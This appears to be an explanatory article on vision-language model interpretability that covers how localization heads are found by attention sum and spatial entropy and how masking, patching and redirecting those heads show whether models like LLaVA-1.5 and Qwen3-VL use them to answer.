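# Attention heads that find the right image region when a vision-language model answers wrongly

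## How a vision-language model gets from an image to an answer

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that also receives an image, encoded as a sequence of vectors, and answers in text. Researchers also call VLMs multimodal large language models or large vision-language models. For example, a user can give a VLM a photograph of a street and ask what the sign on the left says. The language model contains attention heads, which assign weights that set how much each piece of the input draws on every earlier piece. Researchers can overlay a head's weights on the image as a heat map. Some heads, known as localization heads, consistently put their weight on the object that the text names.

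A model can answer wrongly even when its attention heat map highlights the right region. In *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025) show a model that was asked "What number is next exit?" about a road sign. It wrongly answered 100, though its attention was on the right part of the image. In another of their examples, BLIP-2, a model from 2023, was asked for the brand of a clock and answered "ama" instead of "moma".

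The clock looks like a case of blurred letters. The exit number is harder to diagnose. The digits may have become too coarse on their way to the language model for any later step to read. Or they may have stayed legible, but a later step failed to use them, and the model guessed a number that sounds plausible for an exit. The heat map fits both explanations because of how the image travels through the model.

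### From pixels to image tokens

LLaVA-1.5 is the easiest model to follow. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, built it from an existing image encoder, CLIP, an existing language model, Vicuna, and a small network that connects the two. It is old and weak by 2026 standards, but researchers keep using it because each image patch yields exactly one token, so an attention weight on a token is easy to match to a place in the image. Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, used it as a simple baseline alongside a much newer model.

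The software first pads the image to a square and resizes it to 336 by 336 pixels. It then cuts the square into a 24 by 24 grid of 576 patches, each 14 pixels on a side. The encoder turns each patch into a vector of 1,024 numbers over 24 layers. These layers can mix information between any two patches, so although each vector corresponds to one patch's position, some of its content may come from elsewhere in the image.

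Next comes the projector, which converts the encoder's vectors into the format that the language model uses for words. The original LLaVA, as *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) describes it, did this with a single learned matrix:

$$H_v = W \cdot Z_v$$

Here $Z_v$ stands for the encoder's vectors and $H_v$ for the result. LLaVA-1.5 replaces the matrix with a two-layer network. In the larger, 13-billion-parameter version, the projector expands each vector from 1,024 numbers to 5,120, according to the summary of the design in *X-LLaVA* (2024). It processes each vector separately, so it turns the encoder's 576 vectors into 576 new ones, called image tokens.

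Fine detail can disappear at two points along this path, the first of which is the resizing. The images in TextVQA, a dataset of questions about text in pictures, average 954 by 818 pixels. An image that wide shrinks to about a third of its original width, so each patch covers roughly 40 by 40 of the original pixels. A letter 20 pixels tall ends up 7 pixels tall, half the height of a patch.

The encoder can also lose detail. Its vector for each patch has enough room, with 1,024 numbers for a patch of 14 by 14 pixels in three colors, which holds 588. But CLIP learned by matching whole images to whole captions, and this training does little to make an encoder preserve the exact digits on a distant sign. Schaumlöffel and colleagues note that CLIP struggles with tasks that need pixel-level precision. Perceptual resolution is how much of a region's fine detail remains in the image tokens after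 both losses.

Other models vary the scheme. BLIP-2 and its successor InstructBLIP use a connector that condenses the encoder's output into a fixed number of image tokens. No token corresponds to a single patch, so making a heat map also requires tracing which patches fed into each token. InternVL-3.5, the newer model that Schaumlöffel and colleagues examined, splits a large image into tiles of 448 by 448 pixels and encodes each tile separately, along with a shrunken copy of the whole image. It then merges each two-by-two block of tokens into one, but because of the tiling, a small sign can still occupy far more tokens than it would in LLaVA-1.5.

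### From image tokens to words

The language model receives the image tokens, then the question tokens, then a marker that opens the answer, all as one sequence. In the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5, this sequence passes through 32 layers (*From One-to-One to Many-to-Many*, 2026). Each token has a vector that every layer reads from and adds its result to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream.

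A layer consists of a multilayer perceptron, which processes the information at each position separately, and attention heads, which move information between positions. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) starts from this distinction. The exit sign is near the beginning of the sequence and the answer forms at the end, so any information the model takes from the sign has to pass through attention heads.

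A token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it, and the image comes before the question. In LLaVA-1.5, the image tokens are therefore processed the same way in every layer, whether the user asks about the exit or the color of a car. The question can affect only what later tokens take from the image tokens, so researchers who want to see its effect examine the attention weights from text tokens to image tokens.

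After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, it then outputs the most probable token, appends it to the sequence and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

### What an attention head does

Attention heads go back to the transformer, the network design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced for translation. A head computes three vectors from the running vector of each token: a query, a key and a value. To work out what token $i$ receives, it compares the query of token $i$ with the key of each token $j$ that $i$ can draw on:

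$$a_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

The dot product $q_i \cdot k_j$ is large when query and key match. Dividing by the square root of $d$, the length of these vectors, keeps the scores in a range where training works well. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. With these weights the head mixes the value vectors, and a final matrix $W_O$ puts the mixture into the form that the head adds to the running vector of token $i$:

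$$h_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j$$

An attention map shows the weights $a_{ij}$ for one choice of $i$. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads*, take $i$ to be the last token of the text, because by then the model has processed the whole sentence. They keep the weights on the image tokens and arrange them in a grid. These weights usually add up to less than one, since some of the head's attention goes to text. Zhang and colleagues instead take $i$ to be the marker that opens the answer, and average over all the heads in a layer. This average can hide one head's sharp map among many diffuse ones, so the two kinds of map are not interchangeable.

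Queries and keys determine where a head copies from, while the values and the output matrix determine what it copies. Elhage and colleagues stress that these operations are completely separable. For example, two heads could have identical attention maps, with nearly all their weight on the exit sign, while one copies the fact that the patch contains a green rectangle and the other copies the shapes of the digits. Only the second head would help answer the question.

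The attention map also does not show how much information a head copies, because a large weight on a very short value vector adds almost nothing to the result. A single head's map also does not show indirect routes. Information from the sign may move to a word in the question in one layer and from that word to the final token several layers later, without the final token ever putting much weight on the sign itself.

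"Looking", when applied to a model, is shorthand for placing attention weight on the evidence region, the part of the image with the information needed to answer the question. It does not imply that the model understood what that region showed.

### Where an error can arise

The model reports the exit number correctly only if four steps succeed. The encoder must preserve the shapes of the digits in the image tokens. Some heads must place weight on the tokens that cover the sign. Those heads must copy the digits, rather than some other property of the sign, to a position where later layers can use them. In the last step, called the readout, the later layers must turn the copied information into the right words, even when patterns the language model learned from text favor a different number.

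An attention map gives direct evidence about only one of the four steps, finding the region. If the map is in the right place but the answer is wrong, the fault could lie before that step, in the encoding, or after it, in the copying or the readout. There could also be several faults at once. For example, a model may read half-legible digits correctly when the surrounding text points to the same number, but answer wrongly when the text points to a different one.

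Papers divide this chain at different places and use the word "perceive" in conflicting ways. Zhang and colleagues contrast a failure to locate a small object with a failure to perceive its details. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, contrast a failure to perceive the evidence with a failure to use it, and they count attention on the evidence region as a sign that the model perceived it. A wrong answer with a well-placed attention map is therefore a failure of perception in the first usage and a success in the second. It is safer to name the step as encoding, finding, copying or readout.

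### Tools and datasets

Annotators usually mark an evidence region with a bounding box, the smallest upright rectangle that encloses it. Researchers compare a box or outline with the correct one by computing intersection over union (IoU), the area the two share divided by the total area they cover. Two boxes of equal size that share half their area have an IoU of one third. To compare a box with attention weights, researchers first convert the box into image tokens. *Seeing but Not Believing* counts an image token as evidence if its patch overlaps an annotated region at all, so the evidence tokens cover a slightly larger area than the box.

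An attention sink is a token that draws heavy attention whatever the question, without carrying relevant content. Sinks can create bright spots on an attention map that are unrelated to the answer, so some methods correct for them. Head masking means disabling chosen heads during a run to see which abilities the model loses. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to recover a piece of information from a model's internal vectors. If the probe succeeds, the information is present at that point in the model, though the model may not use it.

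Most of the experiments draw on five datasets:

- RefCOCO pairs photographs with short phrases that each refer to one object, and gives the location of that object.
- TextVQA has questions that require reading text in an image, 5,000 of them in the validation set. The dataset does not mark which piece of text holds the answer, so Zhang and colleagues drew those boxes by hand and kept 4,370 questions whose subject appears only once in the image.
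- V* (pronounced "V star") asks about small details in very large images. It has 191 questions, and its images average 2,246 by 1,582 pixels, so that one LLaVA-1.5 patch would cover about 94 by 94 original pixels.
- VisualCoT collects questions from several sources, including scanned documents, receipts and infographics, and supplies evidence boxes that people annotated.
- POPE tests for hallucination by asking whether a given object is present in an image.

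TextVQA scores need careful interpretation because some evaluations, including the original evaluation of LLaVA-1.5, also give the model a transcript of the text in the image, made by a separate character-recognition program. Zhang and colleagues leave the transcript out of their main tests so that the model has to read the text from the image.

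## Selecting heads by how much and how tightly they attend to the image

An attention map can show whether a model found the right region only if it comes from a head that attends to what the text describes, and few heads do. LLaVA-1.5-7B has 1,024 heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers. When Kang and colleagues averaged the heads' maps, the result was too noisy to show where the object was. Some individual heads gave much clearer maps. For example, in image after image, the 24th head of layer 14 (L14 H24) highlighted the object named in the text.

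Their method for finding such heads needs images and matching phrases, but no information about where the objects are:

1. Give the model an image and a phrase from RefCOCO's training set, and record how much attention each head places on each image token from the last token of the phrase. Skip the first two layers, because early layers work differently from the rest.
2. Add up each head's weights on the image tokens, and drop the heads whose total falls below a threshold.
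3. Measure how scattered the map of each remaining head is, and note the ten heads with the least scattered maps.
4. Repeat this for 1,000 random pairs of image and phrase, and count how often each head was among the ten. This count is the head's selection frequency.
5. Rank the heads by selection frequency, and keep the top three as localization heads.

### The attention sum

The attention sum is the total weight that a head places on all image tokens from a given text token. If $a^{\ell,h}_j$ is the weight that head $h$ of layer $\ell$ places on image token $j$, and there are $N$ image tokens, then

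$$S^{\ell,h}_{\mathrm{img}} = \sum_{j=1}^{N} a^{\ell,h}_j$$

This is the share of the head's attention that goes to the image and not to text.

Kang and colleagues averaged this share over the 1,000 samples and sorted the heads from lowest to highest. Most heads had low values, so the sorted values form a curve that stays low and then bends upward. They set the threshold at the point of maximum curvature, where the curve bends most sharply. For LLaVA-1.5-7B the threshold is 0.24, so a head passes if at least about a quarter of its attention goes to the image. In six other models, the same rule gave thresholds between 0.18 and 0.42.

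The code that Kang and colleagues released finds the bend by a chord-distance method, according to *Gaze Heads* (2026), a later paper that adapted the code to a newer model. This method draws a straight line between the two ends of the curve and picks the point farthest from it. Kang and colleagues got the same top three heads with other plausible thresholds, so the exact value matters little.

A large attention sum does not show where in the image the attention goes. A head can pass the threshold whether it spreads its attention evenly over all 576 patches or puts nearly all of it on one attention sink.

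### Spatial entropy

Spatial entropy measures how scattered the above-average patches of an attention map are. To compute it, the software marks every patch whose weight is above the mean of the map. It then groups marked patches that touch, even if only at a corner, into clusters $C_1, C_2, \dots, C_m$. With $|C_i|$ for the number of patches in a cluster, the entropy of the map $A^{\ell,h}$ is

$$H(A^{\ell,h}) = -\sum_{i=1}^{m} P(C_i) \log P(C_i), \qquad P(C_i) = \frac{|C_i|}{\sum_{k=1}^{m} |C_k|}$$

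For example, a map with ten marked patches could have any of these scores, using the natural logarithm:

| Clusters | Calculation | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| One cluster of 10 | −1 × ln 1 | 0 |
| One of 9 and one of 1 | −0.9 × ln 0.9 − 0.1 × ln 0.1 | 0.33 |
| Two of 5 | −2 × 0.5 × ln 0.5 | 0.69 |
| Ten isolated patches | −10 × 0.1 × ln 0.1 | 2.30 |

Kang and colleagues describe the score as running from 0 to 1, but their formula can give values above 1. A 24 by 24 grid has room for 144 patches that do not touch, which together would score 4.97. This does not affect the method, which uses only the order of the scores.

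A tight cluster on the wrong object also scores 0, the best possible score. This happens, for example, when the phrase is "left zebra" and every marked patch lies on the right zebra. Cluster size doesn't affect the score either, so a single patch and a single blob covering half the image both score 0.

A head scores worse when its targets are separate, even if it covers all of them. For the phrase "both zebras", a head that marked five patches on each animal would score 0.69 if the animals stood apart. A head that marked only one zebra would get the better score of 0. RefCOCO avoids most of this problem because each phrase refers to one object. For sentences that mention several objects, Kang and colleagues made a separate map for each noun.

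Peruzzo, Sangineto and colleagues (2022) introduced the measure in *Spatial Entropy as an Inductive Bias for Vision Transformers* and used it to train image models. They reasoned that an object usually fills one connected region or very few. In one of their pictures, a tree splits the view of a bear into two regions.

Peruzzo and colleagues weight each cluster by its above-average attention, whereas Kang and colleagues count its patches. Counting patches penalizes attention sinks less, because a stray patch counts the same however much attention it receives. Suppose nine patches on the object hold half of the above-average attention and one stray patch holds the other half. Counting patches gives an entropy of 0.33, close to that of a clean map, while weighting by attention gives 0.69.

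Peruzzo and colleagues also compute the entropy from the raw scores between queries and keys, before the softmax. When they trained a model with the softmax weights instead, it learned to put all its attention on one patch, which gives an entropy of 0 whatever the image shows. Kang and colleagues use the softmax weights but do not train the model, so they cannot cause this behavior. However, a head that already attends to a single patch still gets a perfect score.

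### From three heads to a box or a mask

To locate an object in a new image, Kang and colleagues take the maps of the three localization heads and blur them slightly to suppress isolated specks. They then add the maps and mark every patch above the mean of the combined map. They draw a convex hull, the tightest outline without dents, around each marked region. The predicted box is the smallest upright rectangle that encloses the largest hull.

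Some tests require a mask, which marks the exact pixels of the object. A grid of 24 by 24 patches is too coarse for that, so Kang and colleagues pass the box to SAM (Segment Anything Model), a separate model that outlines the object in a given box.

A box counts as correct if its IoU with the annotated box is at least 0.5. Masks are scored by cumulative IoU, which is the total overlap between predicted and true masks across all images, divided by the total area they cover. By this measure, LLaVA-1.5-13B scored 71.7 on RefCOCO's validation set with one head, 75.7 with two, 76.1 with three, 76.0 with four and 65.7 with five.

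Adding a fifth head lowered the score in all ten models tested, by between 4 and 13 points. The researchers suggest that extra heads add noise or redundancy. Because the models share this pattern, they also think that about the same number of heads locates objects in each model, despite the models' different sizes and designs.

Part of the drop could also come from the method giving each map equal weight in the sum, so that one poor map can spoil the box. F-LMM, an earlier method, uses the maps of all the heads and trains an extra network to turn them into a mask. With the small model DeepSeek-VL-1.3B, F-LMM scored 75.0 on RefCOCO's validation set, against 56.3 for three heads. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, the scores were almost equal, at 75.2 and 74.2. Small models may therefore spread location information over more heads, although F-LMM's extra network could also have learned some of the localization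 itself.

### How accurate the boxes and masks are

On RefCOCO's validation set, three heads of an unmodified LLaVA-1.5 came close to several models that developers had trained to locate objects:

| Model | Trained to locate objects | Correct boxes (%) | Mask score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-VL-1.3B, three heads | No | 73.2 | 56.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, three heads | No | 86.5 | 74.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, three heads | No | 87.2 | 76.1 |
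| Shikra-7B | Yes | 87.0 | – |
| Ferret-13B | Yes | 89.5 | – |
| CogVLM-17B | Yes | 92.8 | – |
| LISA-7B | Yes | – | 74.1 |
| PSALM | Yes | – | 83.6 |

The comparison with Shikra and Ferret is the fairest, because they use the same underlying language models as LLaVA-1.5. The best systems trained for the task were still well ahead. In Kang and colleagues' comparison, the best earlier method that needed no such training got 65.0% of the boxes right.

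The heads also worked for descriptions that do not name the object, such as "the container used for drinking, located next to the plate". On the test set of ReasonSeg, a dataset of such descriptions, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 48.7, compared with 48.8 for LISA-7B, which uses the same backbone.

LLaVA-1.5 often attended to the right part of the image but gave the wrong coordinates in its answer. On RefCOCOg, a related dataset with longer phrases, the 7-billion-parameter model located 2.9% of the objects correctly in its answers, while the boxes from its three heads were right for 82.3%.

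This gap may reflect the model's difficulty giving coordinates more than how it uses the regions it finds. Kang and colleagues point out that such models mainly learn to describe objects, not to give precise locations. They also suggest that localization heads may support text generation only indirectly. Their selection method cannot test this because, as Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) note in *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision*, it measures how spatially concentrated a head's attention is, not the head's function. Researchers have to disable these heads to find out whether the model needs them.

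The mask scores also depend on SAM. In *Angular Supervision for Visual Object Grounding in Autoregressive Vision-Language Models*, Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026) tested a different method on LLaVA-1.5-7B. The method's heat maps scored 64.6 on RefCOCO's validation set with a simple cutoff and 75.1 with SAM2, SAM's successor. The box accuracies in the table do not depend on SAM, so they are better evidence about the heads.

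Esmaeilkhani and Latecki's method compares each image token's last-layer vector with the directions that the model uses to output the words of the phrase, and highlights the patches that match. It uses no attention maps, yet it scores 75.1, about level with the 74.2 from localization heads. The image tokens come before the phrase, so their vectors cannot depend on it. The method also averages the words, so it cannot distinguish "the man behind the woman" from "the woman behind the man". Its score suggests that a model can locate many RefCOCO objects by matching words to patches, without working out how the objects relate. High accuracy on this dataset is therefore weak evidence that localization heads respond to the full meaning of a phrase.

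### Why the method needs many samples

Neither the attention sum nor the spatial entropy compares the map with the phrase. Even so, the two together pick out heads that follow the phrase, provided that researchers apply them to many samples. Kang and colleagues tested each part of the method on LLaVA-1.5-13B by leaving it out. The figures are percentages of correct boxes on RefCOCO's validation set:

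| Criteria | Same three heads for every image | Three heads chosen anew for each image |
|---|---|---|
| Attention sum only | 23.9 | 23.7 |
| Spatial entropy only | 31.3 | 29.8 |
| Both | 87.2 | 67.4 |

Neither the attention sum nor spatial entropy is enough on its own to select heads. Selecting by attention sum includes heads that attend to the image without focusing on any particular region. Spatial entropy compares each patch only with the mean of the same map, so a head that gives 1% of its attention to the image can still have low entropy if those tiny weights are clustered.

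With both criteria, choosing the heads separately for each image lowers the score by 20 points. In a single image, a head's attention may happen to cluster on the background or the wrong object, with entropy as low as that of a head that found the target. Different heads do this in different images, while a head that follows the phrase forms a cluster nearly every time, because the phrase nearly always refers to one connected object.

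Suppose that 60 heads pass the attention threshold and three of them follow the phrase. If each of these three is among the ten heads with the lowest entropy in 80% of samples, together they fill 2.4 of the ten places on average. The other 57 heads fill the remaining 7.6, so each appears in about 13% of samples on average. Most of the ten heads selected in any one sample are therefore wrong, but after 1,000 samples each of the right heads has been selected about 800 times and each of the others about 130 times.

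Kang and colleagues used annotated outlines to check the ranking afterwards. For every head with a selection frequency of at least 1%, they computed the average IoU between its marked patches and the object's true outline. Heads with a higher selection frequency tended to have a higher IoU, with a Spearman correlation above 0.7 in every model (1 means two rankings agree perfectly). The top three heads also stayed the same when the researchers noted anywhere from one to 14 heads per sample instead of ten.

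A high selection frequency does not ensure that a head follows the text, although they conclude that it does. A head can also be selected consistently because it attends to the same spot in every image. An attention sink in a fixed corner would give a large attention sum, an entropy of 0 and a high selection frequency, whatever the phrase. According to *Gaze Heads*, the released code guards against one such case by discarding heads whose attention concentrates on the bottom row of the image, a pattern specific to LLaVA. The evidence against other fixed patterns in the top heads comes from the outlines and the box accuracies, not from the selection itself.

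Cho, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *GRIT*, select heads in a way that addresses this weakness. They wanted to detect, word by word, when a model misreads an image during its reasoning, so they needed heads whose maps change with each token that the model generates. They first keep the 50 heads with the most attention on the image, much as Kang and colleagues do with the attention sum. Then they rank these heads by

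$$D_h = 1 - \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \cos(A_t, \bar{A})$$

Here $A_t$ is the map of head $h$ at token $t$, $\bar{A}$ is its average map over all $T$ tokens, and the cosine is 1 when two maps have the same pattern. A head that always attends to the same corner scores 0 and is not selected. But a head whose attention moves at random would also score well, so a high score does not show that a head finds the right object either.

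Researchers can test directly whether a head attends to the right object if the images have annotated boxes. *Look at Where You Think* (2026) scores each head by taking the logarithm of the share of its image attention inside the evidence box and subtracting the logarithm of its average share in two control boxes of equal area. A head with 40% of its image attention in the evidence box and 5% in the average control box would score about 2.1, and a head whose attention clusters tightly on the wrong object would score below zero. The ranking came from only 96 questions, but a separate ranking on V* shared six of its top eight heads. Unlike Kang and colleagues' method, this one requires someone to mark the evidence in every image.

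Later comparisons do not always compute selection frequency as Kang and colleagues describe. For its test on Qwen3-VL-8B, *Gaze Heads* averaged each head's maps over all samples and then computed the entropy once. A head that attends to the named object wherever it appears has a spread-out average map, so it can rank below a head that always attends to the same spot. Results from this version may therefore underrate Kang and colleagues' method.

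### When a localization head is split between two objects

A localization head can also fail to single out the right object. Kang and colleagues give LLaVA-1.5-13B an image of a row of bananas and the phrase "third from right", and the model fails to locate the correct one. The attention of L15 H39, one of the model's localization heads, covers both the third and fourth bananas from the right. If the marked patches on the two bananas touch, they form one cluster and the spatial entropy is 0.

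The attention map helps diagnose this error, unlike the one with the exit sign. The head narrowed the row down to two neighboring bananas but did not single out the right one, so the error was already present when the model was locating the region. Kang and colleagues infer that such models struggle to pinpoint exact locations. The map does not show why the head failed to separate the two bananas. The head may have been too imprecise, or the model may have miscounted earlier, so that the last token's query already matched both.

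## Whether the model uses these heads to produce its answer

A head can point at the right object without affecting the answer, because it copies nothing useful or because other heads supply the same information. To find out, researchers change what a head does while the model runs and check whether the answer changes. They have three main ways to do this:

- Masking sets a head's output to zero before it reaches the residual stream. If the model then answers wrongly, it needed the head. If it still answers correctly, the head may do nothing for this task, or another part of the model may do the same job.
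- Patching copies part of a head's computation from one run into another run with a different image or question. The way the answer changes reveals what information the head carries.
- Redirecting keeps the head working but forces its attention onto a region that the researchers choose. If the model then describes that region, the head helps to determine what the model describes.

Any of these can disrupt the model for reasons unrelated to the head's role, so researchers repeat them on randomly chosen heads for comparison.

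### Masking heads that attend to the object

Park and colleagues used masking to find the heads that a model needs when it locates an object. They call them Visual Retrieval Heads (VRHs), after the retrieval heads that fetch facts from long documents in text-only models. Most earlier methods for scoring heads, they noticed, fit a single formula:

$$\bar{\Theta}_{\ell,h} = \Omega_{s \in S}\left[\frac{1}{|Q_s|} \sum_{t \in Q_s} \Phi_{j \in K_s}\left[a^{\ell,h}_{tj}\right]\right]$$

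Here $a^{\ell,h}_{tj}$ is the weight that head $h$ of layer $\ell$ places on image token $j$ from text token $t$, and $K_s$ is the set of image tokens that overlap the annotated box in sample $s$. The formula leaves three things to choose:

- $Q_s$ is the set of text tokens from which to measure attention. They can be tokens of the question or tokens of the answer.
- $\Phi$ turns the weights on the box into one number. It can add them up, or it can give 1 if the head's most-attended token lies in the box and 0 otherwise.
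- $\Omega$ combines the samples. It can average their scores or count how often each head ranks among the best.

Kang and colleagues' method measures attention from the question and counts how often it selects each head. It has no $\Phi$ because it uses spatial entropy instead of annotated boxes.

Park and colleagues settled on answer tokens, the sum and the average. They then changed one choice at a time, masked the 20 top-ranked heads and had the models write box coordinates for objects in RefCOCO. The figures are percentages of correct boxes:

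| Model | No masking | 20 random heads | 20 VRHs | 20 heads scored from question tokens | 20 heads scored by most-attended token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.1 | 86.0 | 7.5 | 7.7 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 91.3 | 91.1 | 20.4 | 51.1 | 33.6 |
| InternVL3-8B | 93.6 | 92.5 | 8.8 | 15.8 | 7.9 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 90.5 | 88.9 | 32.0 | 45.7 | 64.0 |

Masking twenty heads, about 2% of the heads in these models, removed most of the models' ability to locate objects. The models still wrote well-formed boxes, but in the wrong places, so the masking had not simply broken their ability to produce an answer.

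Park and colleagues conclude that the choice between question and answer tokens for scoring heads matters most. The clearest support comes from masking ten heads. In Qwen3-VL-8B, this left 33.4% of the boxes correct when the heads were VRHs and 80.5% when they were heads scored from the question. The other results are more mixed. For InternVL3.5-8B, changing $\Phi$ had a larger effect than changing the tokens. In two of the four models, masking 50 heads scored from the question did more damage than masking 50 VRHs. Scoring from the answer therefore seems mainly to bring the important heads into the top ten or twenty.

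A plausible reason for this is that a head attending to the object while the model processes the question may pick up information that later layers never use, whereas a head attending to it while the model writes a coordinate adds its output at the position where the model predicts the next number.

The same heads also matter for questions that do not ask for a box. Park and colleagues selected heads on RefCOCO and masked them on seven other tests. These are the accuracies for Qwen3-VL-8B, in percent:

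| Test | Subject | No masking | 20 random heads | 20 VRHs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAW | Attributes such as color | 74.8 | 74.3 | 51.0 |
| Spatial457 | Attributes of single objects | 78.2 | 76.4 | 36.9 |
| SpatialRGPT | Sizes of objects | 50.8 | 46.2 | 22.9 |
| CV-Bench | Spatial reasoning | 87.6 | 87.1 | 68.7 |
| MMStar | General visual understanding | 63.0 | 63.3 | 47.7 |
| CountBenchQA | Counting | 88.4 | 89.6 | 74.5 |
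| MathVista | Math problems with images | 66.5 | 69.4 | 43.0 |

Masking VRHs lowered the four models' scores on these tests by 9 to 41 points, while masking random heads never lowered them by more than 5. In one example, an unmasked model correctly identified a utility bike as purple, but with its VRHs masked, it answered that the bike was not clearly visible.

These losses are smaller than the collapse on RefCOCO, partly because a model can guess some of the answers. A model that picks from a few listed colors will sometimes be right by luck, but a guessed box almost never overlaps the right one enough to count as correct.

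In all four models, masking the localization heads selected by Kang and colleagues' method lowered box accuracy less than masking the same number of VRHs. This comparison is stricter than the one with random heads, most of which hardly attend to the object. The result suggests that a head can outline an object well while the model reads the phrase but contribute little when the model writes the coordinates. That would fit Kang and colleagues' result on RefCOCOg, where boxes drawn from three heads were mostly right even though the coordinates LLaVA-1.5 wrote were mostly wrong.

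Masking does not show what information a head passes to the rest of the model. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their method mainly captures where visual evidence comes from, not what information the model extracts from it.

### Redirecting heads to another part of the image

If a head helps determine what the model describes, moving its attention should change the description. *Gaze Heads* tests this on comic strips because panel borders make it easy to tell which region a description fits. It joins six panels into one wide image and asks Qwen3-VL-8B what is happening in each panel in turn. For each head, it records how much attention the last token of the prompt places on each panel.

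Let $A_{k,k}$ be the share of a head's attention that goes to panel $k$ when the question is about panel $k$, averaged over 500 strips. The gaze score is

$$\mathrm{GazeScore} = \frac{1}{6} \sum_{k=1}^{6} A_{k,k}$$

The gaze score penalizes heads that always attend to the same spot. A head that puts 90% of its attention on the first panel regardless of the question scores only 0.15, while one that puts 60% on whichever panel the question names scores 0.60.

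The researchers then redirected the 100 highest-scoring heads, 8.7% of the model's total, to a single panel. Before the softmax, they added a very large number to these heads' attention scores for that panel's tokens and subtracted it from their scores for the other five panels' tokens. They asked the model about the main event in the whole strip and had another AI model judge which panel the answer fitted best. For one strip about a cat, the model's answers included "Cat explores underwater" and "Cat explores space", depending on which panel the researchers had chosen.

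Across 500 new strips, with each panel as the target in turn, the model's answer matched the target 83.1% of the time, compared with 16.7% expected by chance. Redirecting 100 random heads from similar layers gave 14.6%. Redirecting every head gave 0.9%, because the model stopped producing coherent text.

The success rate for randomly chosen heads depends on the pool they come from. When the pool was all heads in the lower half of the gaze ranking, redirection succeeded 38.6% of the time, still far below the rate for the gaze heads. Redirection success also varied with the wording of the question, from 64.7% to 83.1% across five versions.

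In another experiment, the researchers redirected the heads' attention to a new panel every 50 tokens while the model wrote a longer description. The model kept numbering its items in order but described whichever panel the heads were attending to. It apparently used the preceding text to continue the numbering and the redirected heads to get the content.

The same intervention can compare ways of selecting heads. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the chosen panel. The last column is for heads that attend to the image much more than other heads in their layer do, regardless of where in the image they attend.

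| Heads redirected | Gaze heads | Localization heads | Heads with the most image attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45.3 | 24.3 | 10.0 |
| 50 | 63.2 | 41.7 | 36.2 |
| 100 | 83.1 | 60.2 | 69.0 |
| 200 | 73.0 | 58.8 | 58.2 |

Gaze heads and localization heads are mostly different. The two rankings share one head in their top ten and 26 in their top 100, compared with about nine expected by chance. Still, redirecting 100 localization heads changed the answer far more often than redirecting random heads, so localization heads, or at least many heads near the top of that ranking, influence what the model describes.

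The comparison favors gaze heads because the researchers selected them for how they respond to questions about panels, which is close to what the test measures. It may also underrate localization heads because it uses the averaged version of Kang and colleagues' method. Redirection was much weaker in LLaVA-1.5-13B, reaching 39.0% at best, so the result may not hold for the model family in which localization heads are best documented.

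On ordinary photographs, the researchers directed Qwen3-VL-8B's gaze heads at an object's box and asked for the main object in that part of the image. The model named the right object in 76.5% of cases, compared with 25.9% for other heads. But naming a car or summarizing a comic panel requires little fine detail, so the experiment shows that these heads can select the region the model describes, not that the model can read everything in it.

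### What different heads carry

In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used patching to follow a single answer through Qwen3-VL-8B. Each image is a row of four panels, each containing a different shape with a capital letter inside. The prompt contains a question, such as "What is the letter inside the star?", and ends with "Answer:" so that the next token is the letter.

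Each experiment patches something from a source run into a target run. Suppose the model is asked for the letter inside a star in panel 3 in the source run, and for the letter inside a heart in panel 1 in the target run. If the target run then produces the source run's letter, the patch carried the letter itself. If it produces the letter from panel 3 of its own image, the patch carried only a location. If it produces the letter inside the star in its own image, the patch carried the request for a star.

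Gandikota and colleagues used this method to separate four groups of heads. They call the third group gaze heads too, but they selected it differently, so "reading heads" is a clearer name here.

| Heads | Number | Layers | What they carry | Effect of patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding | 16 | 15–21 | The location of the requested shape | Answer moves to the source's location in 85.9% of cases |
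| Relay | 16 | Mostly 19–23 | That location, from the question to the last token | Answer moves to the source's location in 87.5% |
| Reading | 32 | 19–34 | The letter at that location | Answer becomes the source's letter in 93.7% |
| Language | 16 | 19–35 | The language of the answer | Answer changes language in 95.3% |

The binding heads act at the word "star", where they match the request against the image and record the star's location. Relay heads move this location from the text to the last token, where reading heads use it to fetch the letter. Language heads matter when the answer differs between languages. In a version of the task that asks for a shape's name in English, German, French or Chinese, patching the reading heads changed the shape but never the language, while patching the language heads did the reverse.

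Binding heads show that attention maps can be misleading. They attend to the panel with the star, so their maps look like those of a head that copies the answer. To test what they copy, Gandikota and colleagues replaced the value vectors these heads received from the image with those from the source image, which contained different letters. The answer stayed the same in 95.4% of cases. The binding heads had found the right panel but copied its location rather than the letter inside it.

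The same replacement in the reading heads changed the answer to the source's letter in 93.7% of cases, even though the patch used the target run's own attention weights.

The reading heads also show why masking can miss a head's role. When only the word "star" and the 32 reading heads at the last token could attend to the image, the model still gave the right letter in 95.1% of cases, compared with 4.8% when 32 random heads replaced the reading heads. This suggests that the reading heads are enough to fetch the letter. But when the researchers blocked only the reading heads from the image, the model still answered correctly in 88.2% of cases.

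This was because tokens between the word "star" and the end of the prompt had also read the letter, and the last token could get it from them. With both routes blocked, only 2.6% of the answers survived. Masking only the reading heads might therefore have suggested that the model hardly used them.

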